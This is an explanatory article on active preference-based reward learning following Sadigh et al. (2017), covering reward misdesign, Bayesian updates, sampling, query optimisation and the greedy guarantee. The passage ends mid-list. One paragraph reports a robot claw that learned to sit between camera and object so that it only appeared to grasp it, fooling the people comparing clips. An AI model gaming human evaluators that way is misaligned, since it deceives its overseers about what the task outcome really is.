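# Learning robot reward functions by actively asking people to compare trajectories: the method of Sadigh et al. (2017) and its computational cost

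## Learning what a robot should do by asking which motion is better

Active preference-based reward learning is a family of methods for finding out how a person wants a robot to behave. A program computes two possible motions, shows both to the person and asks which is better. From the answers to a series of these questions, it estimates a reward function, a formula that scores any motion by how well it matches what the person wants. The robot can then look for motions that score highly, including in situations the person never judged. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) proposed a version in which the program designs each pair of motions to make the person's answer as informative as possible, so that fewer questions are needed. Designing the pairs takes computing time, because the program must solve an optimisation problem before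 each question.

### Why writing the reward by hand goes wrong

An engineer usually designs a robot's reward function by listing everything that matters about a motion and deciding how much each item counts against the others. For a self-driving car, *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists progress towards the destination, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passenger's experience and several effects on people outside the car. The reward function has to combine all of these into one number.

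Knox and colleagues tested published reward functions from research on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect more reward. They used the functions to score two drives. In one, the car does well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it never leaves its parking place. Nine of the functions were described in enough detail to calculate both scores, and seven of those nine gave the drive with the crash a higher score.

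It is easy to see how this can happen. Suppose a reward pays one point for every metre of progress and takes off 100 points for a collision. A car that crashes after 500 metres scores 400, and a parked car scores nothing. Each term looks sensible when read alone, and the fault lies in the exchange rate between them. The two functions that passed this test failed a stricter one. Knox and colleagues worked out the crash rate at which each function is indifferent between driving and staying parked, and none of the nine demanded safer driving than their rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. (One of the nine came from a racing video game, where the standards of real roads hardly apply.)

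All eight of the research teams that told Knox and colleagues how they had arrived at their rewards had written a weighted sum and then adjusted the weights, or the list of items, until the learned driving looked satisfactory. A reward tuned this way may suit only the conditions in which the engineer tuned it. The practice has persisted. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the same loop of writing, training, watching and editing, and proposes using people's comparisons to correct the hand-written reward. The 2017 method instead learns the weights themselves from comparisons.

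### Demonstrations, scores and comparisons

An older approach to the problem is for a person to show the robot what to do. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain a set of demonstrations. It assumes that the demonstrations are close to the best possible, which is often false in robotics.

Demonstrating a task is difficult partly because a robot arm may have seven joints, while the device for steering it has fewer controls. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, asked 15 people to steer such an arm from a keyboard, bringing its hand to a goal while keeping it low and clear of an obstacle. Many struggled, and several said so in their comments. Each participant trained the robot twice, once with five demonstrations and once with a single demonstration followed by 15 comparisons.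 They judged the robot trained with comparisons significantly better at the task. The robot trained on demonstrations alone often did not try to reach the goal.

Clumsy steering does not fully explain that failure, which Palan and colleagues traced to learned rewards that put too much weight on avoiding collisions. This mattered when they tested the robot with the obstacle closer than in training. They expected more varied training and better-chosen features to help. Participants also did not rate the system with comparisons as easier to use, and some complained about the wait for each question.

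People who can steer well may still not demonstrate the driving they want from a robot. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, had 15 people drive in a simulator and later return as passengers to experience four driving styles: an aggressive one, a defensive one, another participant's, and their own, which the researchers had disguised with different scenery and smoothed steering. Overall, people preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own. They mostly believed they were choosing their own style, but on each task between 46 and 67 per cent failed to identify it.

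When Basu and colleagues looked at the four driving tasks separately, the difference was significant on only two, and on one task the average choice was *more* aggressive than the participants' own driving. The sample was small and young, and the simulator gave no sensation of movement. Still, the study gives reason to doubt that a car should copy its owner, and it suggests that what people want changes with the situation. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, adds that people habitually avoid or seek risk even when that is a poor choice, and their demonstrations include those habits.

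*Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) starts from the premise that people cannot reliably score a robot's motion, for example out of ten, which is a reason to ask them for comparisons instead. *Preference-based reinforcement learning* (Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2012) raises a related problem, that numerical feedback is often unavailable, or that designers set it arbitrarily because the learning algorithm requires numbers. In the case of the two drives above, almost anyone can say that staying parked is better than crashing halfway, but it is far from obvious how many points better it is.

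Such judgements are "sometimes easy", as Knox and colleagues put it, but they can be hard when two motions are nearly alike or when each is better in a different respect. The person also judges only what is visible. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) recounts a case in which researchers tried to teach a robot claw to grasp objects, using people's comparisons of short video clips. The claw learned to move between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to be holding the object when it was not. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues to depth. Comparing motions requires neither skilled steering nor a numerical scale, but it does depend on the person seeing what actually happened.

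### The problem in symbols

The method needs a description of motion precise enough for a computer to search. Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, set it out as follows. The state x(t) describes the system at time step t. For a car, it might hold the positions, headings and speeds of that car and its neighbours. The action u(t) is what the robot does at that step, such as a steering angle and an acceleration. The dynamics f give the next state:

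x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t))

A trajectory, written ξ, is a finite sequence of states and actions, (x(0), u(0)), …, (x(T), u(T)), that satisfies this equation, so a car cannot jump sideways.

Next come the features, measured properties of a trajectory such as average speed or closeness to other cars. The vector φ(ξ) collects them. The reward is a weighted sum of these features:

R(ξ) = w·φ(ξ)

Here w is a vector with one weight per feature. The designer supplies φ, and the person's answers have to reveal w.

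A person's choice between two trajectories gives information about their weights w. Suppose there are two features, speed and closeness to other cars, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Trajectory A has features (0.9, 0.7) and trajectory B has (0.6, 0.2), so A is faster and drives closer to other cars. Someone with weights (0.6, −0.8) prefers B, because A's reward is −0.02 and B's is 0.20. With weights (0.9, −0.3), the rewards are 0.60 for A and 0.48 for B, so the person prefers A. The preference depends only on the difference between the trajectories' features. If ψ is the features of A minus those of B, here (0.3, 0.5), the person prefers A exactly when w·ψ is greater than zero.

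Each possible ψ therefore divides the space of weights in two along a flat boundary through the origin, and the person's answer indicates which side w is on. People make mistakes, so the method treats each answer as evidence rather than proof. Multiplying every weight by the same positive number doesn't change any preference, so comparisons can reveal only the direction of w. For this reason, Biyik and colleagues restrict w to vectors of length at most 1.

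The weighted sum is a strong assumption, because comparisons can correct how much speed counts relative to safety but cannot add a feature that the engineer forgot. If no feature measures how hard the car brakes, no choice of weights can express a dislike of hard braking itself. The engineer therefore still has to list what matters, which was half of the original job.

The dynamics above are deterministic, meaning that the current state and action determine the next state. Given the starting state x(0) and the actions u(0), u(1) and so on, a computer can therefore apply f repeatedly to compute the entire trajectory and its features. Specifying a query, in which a person compares two trajectories, needs only one starting state and two sequences of actions.

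A query is therefore a list of numbers. With two controls and 50 time steps, each trajectory takes 100 numbers, and the pair takes 200 plus the starting state. An optimisation program can adjust the list, recompute the two trajectories and check whether the query has become more useful. Since f generates the states, every candidate obeys the dynamics, and the program only has to keep the starting state and the actions within their permitted limits. If chance affected the motion, the same list could lead to many different trajectories, so it would not determine what the person sees. Biyik and colleagues point out that their methods extend easily to such systems if the program chooses from trajectories computed beforehand.

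The method can also account for other moving agents. Bıyık and Sadigh write the dynamics as x(t+1) = f(x(t), u_H(t), u_R(t)), where u_H denotes the actions being judged and u_R the actions of the other robots. A query contains a starting state, one sequence of actions for the other robots, and two alternative sequences for u_H. Because the starting state and the other robots' actions are the same in both trajectories, any difference between them comes from the behaviour being judged.

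### One bit per answer

The weakness of comparisons is that each one conveys little information. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) points out that the answer to a two-way question carries only one bit, the amount needed to decide between two equally likely possibilities. A demonstration, by contrast, contains an action for every time step. Palan and colleagues describe comparisons as more accurate but less informative than demonstrations.

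Ten two-way answers can distinguish at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, cases. Suppose there are four weights and each must be placed at one of ten levels, which makes 10,000 combinations. Identifying the right combination with certainty would take 14 answers, even if the questions were chosen perfectly and the person never made a mistake.

An answer provides at most one bit, and most questions yield less. If the answers so far make it 90 per cent likely that the person will choose A, even an error-free reply yields only about 0.47 bits on average, and a question whose answer is certain yields nothing. Pairs picked at random will include many such uninformative questions. Active learning addresses this by having the learning program choose its own questions based on the answers it already has. In the simplest case, the ideal question splits the remaining possibilities in half.

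### Preference learning before 2017

Before Sadigh and colleagues, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) had already learned from actively chosen comparisons in *APRIL*. Their motivation was swarm robotics, where the desired behaviour belongs to the swarm as a whole. An expert can hardly write a reward for a single robot or demonstrate what it should do, but can often still tell which of two results is better. In their method, the expert repeatedly compares a new behaviour with the best one so far. On two standard test problems, driving an underpowered car up a hill and scheduling a cancer treatment, a couple of dozen comparisons were enough to learn a competent policy (a rule for choosing actions). Akrour and colleagues mainly wanted a good policy, and modelled the expert's preferences accurately only as far as that helped them find one.

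Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, came closer to the kind of question Sadigh et al. later used. Their program runs two policies briefly from the same starting state and asks an expert which run is preferable, choosing its queries so that it needs few of them. The goal is again to learn a policy that the expert has in mind. Fürnkranz and colleagues built a more general framework on preferences between trajectories, though their first algorithm used it to rank the actions available in a given state.

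Sadigh et al. (2017) set out to learn the reward function itself, and they considered the questions their method asks to be its novel part. They applied label ranking, a branch of machine learning concerned with putting options in order, to continuous trajectories of a dynamical system in environments where other people or robots are also moving. Their program synthesises both trajectories in each query directly, subject to the system's dynamics, instead of running candidate policies and comparing the results. Because the learned reward depends strongly on the environments and trajectories used in training, the program computes new trajectories for each query, looking for the situation in which a person's choice would rule out the most candidate weights.

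## How one answer changes the estimate of the reward

If people never made mistakes, each answer would let the program delete every candidate w on the wrong side of the plane w·ψ = 0, which is perpendicular to ψ. With each further query, the remaining weights would form a narrower wedge around the true ones.

If each answer permanently eliminates the weights that disagree with it, someone who misreads one video and answers wrongly eliminates their own true weights. The usual remedy is to keep every candidate and change only its probability. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (Basu, Singhal and Dragan, 2018) describes this as updating a belief, which is a probability distribution over the possible weights.

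### From a choice to a probability

To update the belief, the program needs to know how likely each answer would be if a particular w were the true one. Bıyık and Sadigh use the logistic formula:

P(I | w) = 1 / (1 + exp(−I w·ψ))

Here, I is +1 if the person picks A and −1 if they pick B, and w·ψ is the reward of A minus the reward of B. When the two rewards are equal, the formula gives each answer a probability of 50 per cent. The person picks A 60 per cent of the time if its reward is higher by 0.4, and 88 per cent of the time if it is higher by 2. The formula comes from psychology, where Luce's choice axiom holds that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on which other options are available.

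Bayes' rule then combines the answer with what the program believed before:

p(w | I) ∝ P(I | w) p(w)

The program multiplies the old probability of each w by the probability of the observed answer given that w, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. The new belief becomes the starting point for the next answer. After ten answers, the belief at any w is the original belief times ten such factors, rescaled. This assumes that the answers are independent of one another once w is fixed. Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh (2021) state this assumption explicitly in *APReL*, a paper presenting a software library for these methods. The order of the answers therefore makes no difference, and an answer from a tired person at the end of a session counts as much as their first.

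Before any answers, the belief is typically uniform over the unit ball, the set of all weight vectors of length at most 1. The length must be limited because a uniform distribution over all possible weight vectors cannot have a total probability of 1.

Although w and 10w rank all trajectories the same way, they give different probabilities that the person will pick the better one. If A is ahead by 0.4 under w, it is ahead by 4 under 10w, and the probability of picking A rises from 60 to 98 per cent. The length of w therefore also measures the person's consistency, and a maximum length of 1 limits how consistent the formula can take the person to be. That limit depends on the size of ψ, and so on the units of the features. If an engineer switches from metres to centimetres, one entry of ψ becomes a hundred times larger, and the formula then implies that people hardly ever make mistakes about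 distance. In APReL's *Example*, a tutorial for the library, the program puts the features on a common scale by subtracting each one's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The tutorial presents this as an optional step that sometimes speeds up learning, but the scaling also determines how much noise the formula allows for.

### An update with four candidates

Suppose there are two features, speed and distance from other cars, and only four possible weight vectors, (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6), (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1), each with a starting probability of 0.25. The first vector rewards only speed, and the last rewards only distance. The program shows a pair with ψ = (2, −2), so A is two units faster than B and two units closer to other cars. The reward gaps w·ψ for the four vectors are 2, 0.4, −0.4 and −2.

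The person picks A. The logistic formula gave that answer probabilities of 0.88, 0.60, 0.40 and 0.12 under the four candidates. Because all four started out equally likely, the program only has to divide these numbers by their sum, 2, to get the new belief of 0.44, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.06. It now looks unlikely that the person cares only about distance, but a few more answers could still make that candidate likely again.

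Bıyık and Sadigh estimate w as the mean of the belief. In this example, one answer moves the estimate from (0.60, 0.60), which weights the two features equally, to (0.80, 0.40), which gives speed twice the weight of the other feature.

### A simpler formula for the sampler

In practice, the program replaces the logistic formula with another one when it updates the belief:

min(1, exp(I w·ψ))

Every w that agrees with the answer gets the value 1, and for a w that disagrees, the value shrinks exponentially from 1 as the disagreement grows. Biyik and colleagues make the replacement to speed up sampling, and describe the new function as log-concave with a peak value that is always one.

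A function is log-concave if, between any two points on the graph of its logarithm, the graph never dips below the straight line joining them. The replacement is log-concave because its logarithm, min(0, I w·ψ), is flat on one side of the plane and slopes straight down on the other. The uniform belief over the ball is also log-concave, and multiplying log-concave functions gives another log-concave function. The belief therefore stays log-concave after any number of answers, and Sadigh and colleagues describe the distribution over the hypothesis space this way in their abstract.

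This helps because a log-concave distribution has only one peak, though it may be flat, so a program exploring the distribution at random cannot get stuck on a lower one. Sampling exactly from such distributions is still computationally hard, but *Estimating the Volume of a Union of Convex Bodies* (2026) describes a long line of randomised methods that sample as accurately as required when the region is convex, as a ball is.

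The logistic formula is also log-concave, so log-concavity cannot be the whole reason for replacing it. The replacement is simpler. Its logarithm is zero when the answer agrees with w and equals the (negative) reward gap when the answer disagrees.

The drawback is that the values for the two answers no longer sum to one. For the candidate (0.8, 0.6), the replacement gives 1 for A and 0.67 for B, a total of 1.67. In general, the total is 1 + exp(−|w·ψ|), which is 2 for an exact tie and close to 1 when the gap is wide. Whichever answer the person gives, the replacement equals the logistic value multiplied by this total. Each update therefore gives extra probability, by a factor of up to two, to weights under which the two trajectories are nearly tied, and these factors multiply over many answers.

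The table shows the belief after the person picks A, with rounded figures.

| Candidate w | Reward gap w·ψ | Error-free person | Logistic | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | −0.4 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| (0, 1) | −2 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

If the person saw the same pair repeatedly and always picked A, the replacement would keep the first two candidates equally probable. The logistic belief would shift steadily towards (1, 0), because someone with weights (0.8, 0.6) would be expected to pick B occasionally. After a single answer the practical difference is small, with the directions of the two mean estimates only about 3.5 degrees apart. But the replacement is not a model of how people choose, because its probabilities for the two answers do not sum to one. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan et al.,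 2019) uses a choice model whose probabilities do sum to one, and one of its proofs depends on this.

### Holding the belief as a set of samples

With four candidates, the program can store the belief as four numbers. But real weights vary continuously, and the belief becomes a product of many factors with no simple formula for its total or mean. Bıyık and Sadigh therefore represent the belief by M weight vectors drawn at random from it, with M = 1,000 in their experiments. The samples are denser where the belief is high. To estimate the chance that the person will pick A in a new query, the program computes that chance for each sample and averages the results.

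The samples come from a method that Haario, Saksman and Tamminen (2001), in *An adaptive Metropolis algorithm*, designed for distributions whose shape nobody knows in advance. Applied to the weights, it works like this:

1. Start at any w inside the unit ball.
2. Propose a new point at random from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution centred on the current one.
3. If the new point lies outside the ball, reject it. Otherwise, divide the belief at the new point by the belief at the current one. If the ratio is 1 or more, move there, and if it is smaller, move with a probability equal to the ratio.
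4. Record the current position, counting it again if the program did not move.
5. After an initial period, reshape the Gaussian to match the spread of all the positions so far, and repeat from step 2.

In the example above, with the replacement formula and a uniform starting belief over the whole ball, a program at (0.8, 0.6) that proposes a move to (0.6, 0.8) computes a ratio of 0.67, so it accepts the move about two times in three. It always accepts the reverse move. It accepts a move from (0.8, 0.6) to (0, 1) only about 14 per cent of the time. In the long run, the program visits each region in proportion to its probability. It uses only ratios, so it never has to calculate the total that would make the belief sum to one.

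Step 5 makes the method adaptive. If the proposed jumps are too long, the program rejects most of them, and if they are too short, it explores slowly. The right length also depends on direction, because after several answers the belief may be narrow along one combination of features and wide along another. Haario and colleagues take the covariance of the past positions, which measures their spread in every direction, and multiply it by 2.4²/d, where d is the number of weights. They add a tiny constant so that the Gaussian always has some width in every direction.

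During the initial period the Gaussian is fixed, and *Choosing the right MCMC sampler* (2026) gives the identity matrix as the typical covariance, which means a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. That would be too wide for these weights, because with four features about 91 per cent of proposals would land outside the ball even when made from its centre.

The standard theory of such random walks requires each step to depend only on the current position, so it does not apply when steps use the whole history. Haario and colleagues proved that averages over the samples still converge to the right values if the distribution covers a bounded region and its density is bounded. Both conditions hold here because the weights lie in the unit ball and the likelihood never exceeds one. However, the proof covers what happens as the number of samples grows without limit, and does not establish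 how accurate 1,000 samples will be.

The program runs the sampler again after every answer because the old samples represent the old belief. If it kept them and adjusted their probabilities instead, as with the four candidates above, it would soon have too few plausible samples. For example, if each answer ruled out half of the samples, only about one of 1,000 would remain after ten answers. A new run draws all 1,000 from the region that is still plausible, but it requires extra computing before each question.

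In APReL's tutorial, a person compares trajectories of a car that has to climb out of a valley to reach a flag. The features are the car's lowest position, highest position and average speed. After ten answers, their estimated weights were −0.28, 0.73 and 0.62. A separate learning program, trained to maximise the resulting reward, drove the car to the flag. The negative first weight rewards reversing, which the car must do to gain momentum. If the car could drive straight out of the valley, the same weights would still reward reversing, although the person presumably only wanted it to reach the flag.

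### When people do not fit the formula

Suppose the person in the four-candidate example sees the same pair a second time and picks B. An error-free model would have no candidates left. The logistic belief becomes 0.15, 0.35, 0.35 and 0.15, as if the person were nearly indifferent between the two trajectories. That is reasonable if they made a mistake, but not if they changed their mind or a different passenger gave the second answer. A log-concave belief cannot have two separate peaks, because if two weight vectors are equally probable, the one halfway between them must be at least as probable as either. Mixed answers from someone who wants speed and someone who wants distance would therefore pull the estimate towards a compromise that may suit neither. No w can represent a person who consistently prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, because the reward puts all trajectories in a single order.

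The formula also makes the chance of a mistake depend only on the reward gap, but some questions are harder for other reasons. In a pilot study with a few people, Basu, Singhal and Dragan estimated a rationality coefficient, β, which multiplies the reward gap in the logistic formula. It averaged 1.6 when people only compared trajectories, and 5.65 when they also said which feature had decided their choice. With a reward gap of 0.4, those values mean that people would pick the better trajectory 65 and 91 per cent of the time, respectively. The extra question may have made people think harder, and most of them felt that it helped. But the program also chose different pairs for that condition, which differed in only a few features and may have been easier to judge.

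No single value of β fits both conditions, and the replacement formula, as Palan and colleagues write it, has no β. If β is too low, the program learns less from each answer than it could, and if it is too high, a mistaken answer shifts the estimate too far. In the example, an answer of A favours (0.8, 0.6) over (0.6, 0.8) by about 1.5 to 1 when β is 1, and by almost 10 to 1 when β is 5.65. If (0.6, 0.8) were correct and the person chose A by mistake, the program would need several good answers to recover.

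A missing feature does more lasting damage because the errors it causes are all in the same direction. Suppose the person cares about distance and not about speed, but also hates hard braking, which no feature measures. In every pair, the car that keeps its distance does so by braking hard, so the person picks the other one. After five such answers with ψ = (2, −2), the logistic belief assigns a probability of 86 per cent to (1, 0), the candidate that rewards only speed. More questions of this kind would raise the probability of this wrong candidate further.

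In a blog post about their 2018 paper, Bıyık and Sadigh call the weighted sum a "pretty mild" assumption because the features could come from a neural network, though the same post lists learning the features as future work. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* replaces the weighted sum with a more flexible function, but that alone does not add measurements missing from the features.

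## How the 2017 method builds its next question

After each answer updates the program's belief about the weights, the 2017 method looks for the single question whose answer should narrow that belief most, without considering later questions. This approach is called greedy. Planning the whole session in advance would be ideal, but the plan would have to cover every possible run of answers. For ten two-way questions, it would contain 1,023 questions, one for each situation that could arise, and the person would see only ten of them. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, note that finding the best plan is in general NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient way to do it.

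### The volume an answer removes

If answers were error-free, the program could value one by the share of candidate weights it eliminates. With noisy answers, it can instead measure how much probability the update takes away. The belief starts with a total mass of 1, and because P(I | w) is never more than 1, multiplying by it lowers the total. The amount lost is the volume removed, which Basu and colleagues write as

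Σ [p(w) − p(w) P(I | w)] = E[1 − P(I | w)]

The sum, which becomes an integral for continuous weights, runs over all candidates, and E is the average over the current belief. A candidate loses none of its mass if it made the answer certain, and almost all of it if it made the answer nearly impossible. The program has to measure the loss before rescaling the belief, because rescaling brings the total back to 1.

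With error-free answers and a uniform belief, the volume removed is the fraction of the unit ball on the side of the plane w·ψ = 0 that the answer rules out. When answers are noisy, the belief decreases gradually on that side instead of dropping to zero at the plane.

The four equally likely candidates are again (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6), (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1), where the first weight is for speed and the second for distance from other cars. If the answer to the question with ψ = (2, −2) is A, the replacement formula gives these candidates the values 1, 1, 0.67 and 0.14. Their average is 0.70, so the answer removes 0.30. An answer of B gives the same values in reverse order, so it also removes 0.30.

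### Why the score uses the smaller volume

The program has to choose a question before it knows the answer, and the two answers can remove very different volumes. The 2017 method scores a question by the smaller of the two. As Bıyık and Sadigh restate it, the program solves

max over x(0), u_R, u_A, u_B of min{E[1 − P(A | w)], E[1 − P(B | w)]}

As before, x(0) is the starting state and u_R is the other agents' actions. The person compares two action sequences, u_A and u_B.

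Suppose ψ = (2, 2), so A is faster than B and farther from other cars. All four candidates give A the higher reward. If the person picks A, the replacement formula gives every candidate the value 1, so the answer removes no volume. Picking B would remove a volume of 0.90. The program takes the minimum of the two volumes, so the question scores 0. If it used the larger volume or the average (0.45) instead, it would choose this question over ψ = (2, −2). Every candidate makes B unlikely, so the person would probably pick A and the program would learn nothing.

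Basu and colleagues discount unlikely answers in another way, by weighting each volume by the probability of the answer. Bıyık proved that, for two-way questions under the logistic formula, this selects the same question as maximizing the smaller volume. Let p be the probability of A, averaged over the belief. The logistic probabilities of the two answers sum to one, so A removes 1 − p and B removes p. The smaller volume is min(p, 1 − p), and the expected volume is 2p(1 − p). Both depend only on the distance between p and 0.5 and fall as that distance grows, so they rank all questions identically. The proof does not cover the replacement formula, whose two values sum to more than one.

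Under the logistic formula, the method looks for questions whose answers it cannot predict. Bıyık and Sadigh compare this to uncertainty sampling, a common active learning strategy in which the program asks about the case it is least sure of.

The scores change after the person answers. The table gives the scores for three questions, first with the four candidates equally likely and then after the person has picked A for ψ = (2, −2). After that answer, the replacement formula gives the candidates probabilities of 0.36, 0.36, 0.24 and 0.05.

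| Belief | ψ | A removes | B removes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any answer | (2, −2) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Before any answer | (2, 2) | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Before any answer | (1, −2) | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| After one answer of A | (2, −2) | 0.12 | 0.43 | 0.12 |
| After one answer of A | (2, 2) | 0 | 0.91 | 0 |
| After one answer of A | (1, −2) | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

Repeating the first question is now worth only 0.12, because the person would probably pick A again. The best of the three is ψ = (1, −2), in which A is one unit faster than B but two units closer to other cars. Only (1, 0), the candidate that rewards speed alone, gives A the higher reward, so the question separates it from (0.8, 0.6), the other candidate that the first answer left most likely.

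### Searching for a pair of trajectories

In the table, ψ could take any value. In a real system, the program can change ψ only through the starting state and the actions. Both trajectories in a question share a starting state, but Biyik and colleagues allow the next question to start from a different one.

The search needs to know how the score responds to a small change in each action. The program can calculate this from the samples that represent the belief. It keeps the same 1,000 weight vectors throughout the search for a question, so each volume is an average of 1,000 simple terms:

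V_A = 1 − (1/M) Σ min(1, exp(w_m·ψ))

Here w_m is the m-th of M samples, and V_B has −w_m·ψ in place of w_m·ψ. The program can differentiate this expression with respect to ψ, then ψ with respect to the states, and then the states with respect to the actions. The last step has to include the effect of each action on all later states, since an early turn of the steering wheel changes every later position of the car.

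This works only if the features change smoothly. In Bıyık's driving experiments, closeness to the other car is the average of exp(−7a² − 3b²) over the trajectory, where a and b are the horizontal and vertical distances between the two cars. A feature that was 1 in a collision and 0 otherwise would have no useful slope, because a small change in steering would nearly always leave it unchanged.

Bıyık and Sadigh search with a quasi-Newton method. Newton's method uses the slope and curvature of the score to decide how far to move, but with 200 action values it would need a 200-by-200 table of second derivatives at every step. A quasi-Newton method estimates the curvature from how the slope changes between steps. It works best on smooth functions, but the score here is the smaller of two volumes, so it has a kink wherever the two are equal, and the best questions are often at those points.

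Suppose the search starts from a pair with ψ = (2, −0.5). Only the candidate (0, 1) gives B the higher reward, so the answer A would remove 0.10, the answer B would remove 0.54, and the score is 0.10. The slope shows that moving trajectory A closer to the other cars would raise the score, so the program adjusts A's steering. When the search reaches ψ = (2, −2), two candidates rank A higher, two rank B higher, and the score is 0.30.

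With ψ = (4, −4), the same two candidates are on each side, but the differences in reward are twice as large, so the score rises to 0.38. A search using the replacement formula therefore keeps increasing the difference between the trajectories until it reaches the limits of the system. The logistic formula, by contrast, gives both pairs the highest possible score, 0.5, and *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık et al.) shows that two identical trajectories would get that score too.

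The search can also stop too early. Palan and colleagues point out that the problem is non-convex, meaning the score can have many separate peaks, and the program is guaranteed to reach only a local one. No small change improves a question at a local peak, but a very different question might be much better. They warn that in a system with many controls, both trajectories in a question at a local peak may be uninformative. Bıyık and Sadigh suspected that this was why the method did poorly in two of their simulations, landing a spacecraft and tossing a ball.

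In the four-candidate example, the program can get stuck at ψ = (2, 2). All four candidates rank A higher there, and they still do after any small change to ψ, so the replacement formula keeps the score at exactly 0 and the slope is 0 in every direction. This becomes more likely as the belief narrows, because the remaining samples rank more and more pairs the same way. The features can also cause this problem. If two cars start one unit apart horizontally, Bıyık's closeness feature is below 0.001 and almost flat, so following the slope does little to bring them together.

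Researchers sometimes limit what the program can vary. Bıyık and Sadigh fixed the other vehicles' actions in their experiments to get more realistic trajectories, and in some of his later experiments Bıyık also fixed the starting state. Both restrictions make the search smaller, but they also rule out some situations that might have revealed more about the person's preferences, such as another car cutting in.

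### The full procedure

The full method, including the belief update, takes as inputs the dynamics f, the features φ, the number of questions N and the number of samples M.

```
 1  p(w) ← uniform distribution over the unit ball
 2  for i = 1 to N:
 3      draw samples w_1, ..., w_M from p(w) by adaptive Metropolis
 4      pick initial values for x(0), u_R, u_A and u_B
 5      repeat:
 6          ξ_A ← trajectory from x(0) under f with actions u_A and u_R
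 7          ξ_B ← trajectory from x(0) under f with actions u_B and u_R
 8          ψ   ← φ(ξ_A) − φ(ξ_B)
 9          V_A ← 1 − (1/M) Σ min(1, exp( w_m·ψ))
10          V_B ← 1 − (1/M) Σ min(1, exp(−w_m·ψ))
11          score ← min(V_A, V_B)
12          if no small permitted change raises the score, leave the loop
13          adjust x(0), u_R, u_A and u_B by a quasi-Newton step
14      show ξ_A and ξ_B to the person
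15      I ← +1 if the person picks A, −1 if the person picks B
16      p(w) ← p(w) · min(1, exp(I w·ψ)), rescaled to sum to one
17  draw new samples from p(w) and return their mean
```

The person takes part only in lines 14 and 15. Before each question, they wait while the program draws new samples and searches for a new pair, the two steps that take most of the method's computing time. The program cannot prepare the next question while the person answers the current one unless it guesses their answer, because line 3 depends on the belief from line 16.

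The sampler works without the rescaling in line 16, so the program can store the past ψ vectors and answers and multiply the corresponding factors whenever it needs the belief at some w.

### What the greedy guarantee covers

Choosing one question at a time, as this greedy method does, could be short-sighted, because a question that looks poor now might make an excellent one possible later. Sadigh and colleagues proved a bound on the number of questions the method needs. In Bıyık and Sadigh's restatement, if the greedy method asks ln(1/ε) times as many questions as the best adaptive strategy, it removes at least 1 − ε times as much volume. In an adaptive strategy, each question may depend on all the previous answers.

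For example, the greedy method needs about 23 questions to guarantee removing 90 per cent as much volume as the best possible ten-question strategy, because ln 10 is about 2.3. It needs about 46 to guarantee 99 per cent. With only ten questions, it is guaranteed to remove about 63 per cent as much. These are worst cases, and the method may do much better.

The proof depends on submodularity, the mathematical term for diminishing returns. Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, explain it with sensors that monitor an area. An extra sensor adds more coverage when there are few sensors than when there are many, since a later one is more likely to overlap with those already in place. In symbols, a function F of a set of items is submodular if

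F(S ∪ {e}) − F(S) ≥ F(T ∪ {e}) − F(T)

whenever the set T contains all of S and e is an item outside T. Golovin and Krause extended the idea to decisions made one at a time, where each result can influence the next choice. In their version, the expected benefit of an item must never grow as more results come in. They showed that this holds when each test rules out hypotheses and the benefit is the probability mass ruled out.

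The volume removed by noisy answers also has diminishing returns if the program measures it without rescaling. Each answer multiplies every candidate's mass by a number no greater than 1, so it never increases the mass that a later answer could remove from that candidate.

This holds even though the table shows the score of ψ = (1, −2) rising from 0.16 to 0.23 after the first answer. The 0.23 is a share of the remaining mass. The first answer removed 0.30 of the original mass, and 0.23 of the remaining 0.70 is 0.16, the same amount as before. For a repeat of ψ = (2, −2), the amount drops from 0.30 to 0.08.

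The guarantee is about expected volume, so it also depends on how the probabilities of the answers change. Let x be the mass that would remain after an answer of A, and y the mass after B. Under the logistic formula, the total mass before the question is x + y, so the probability of A is x/(x + y), and that answer removes y. Adding the corresponding term for B gives an expected loss of 2xy/(x + y). Earlier answers can only reduce x and y, and this expected loss falls when either does.

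Diminishing returns limit how far the greedy method can fall behind the best strategy. Suppose the best strategy uses ten questions. Asking those ten questions now would close the whole gap between the volume the greedy method has removed and the volume the best strategy removes. Asking a question later doesn't make it remove more volume on average, so the best single question, which the greedy method picks, must close at least a tenth of the gap on average. After ten steps at most 0.9¹⁰, or 35 per cent, of the gap remains, and after 23 steps at most 9 per cent. The general formula with the logarithm is a slightly looser version of this calculation.

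The argument assumes that the program really does find the best question each time. When Bıyık and Sadigh extended the guarantee to questions chosen in groups, they listed the errors they were ignoring, and three of them also apply to the one-at-a-time method:

- The program estimates each volume from a finite set of weight samples.
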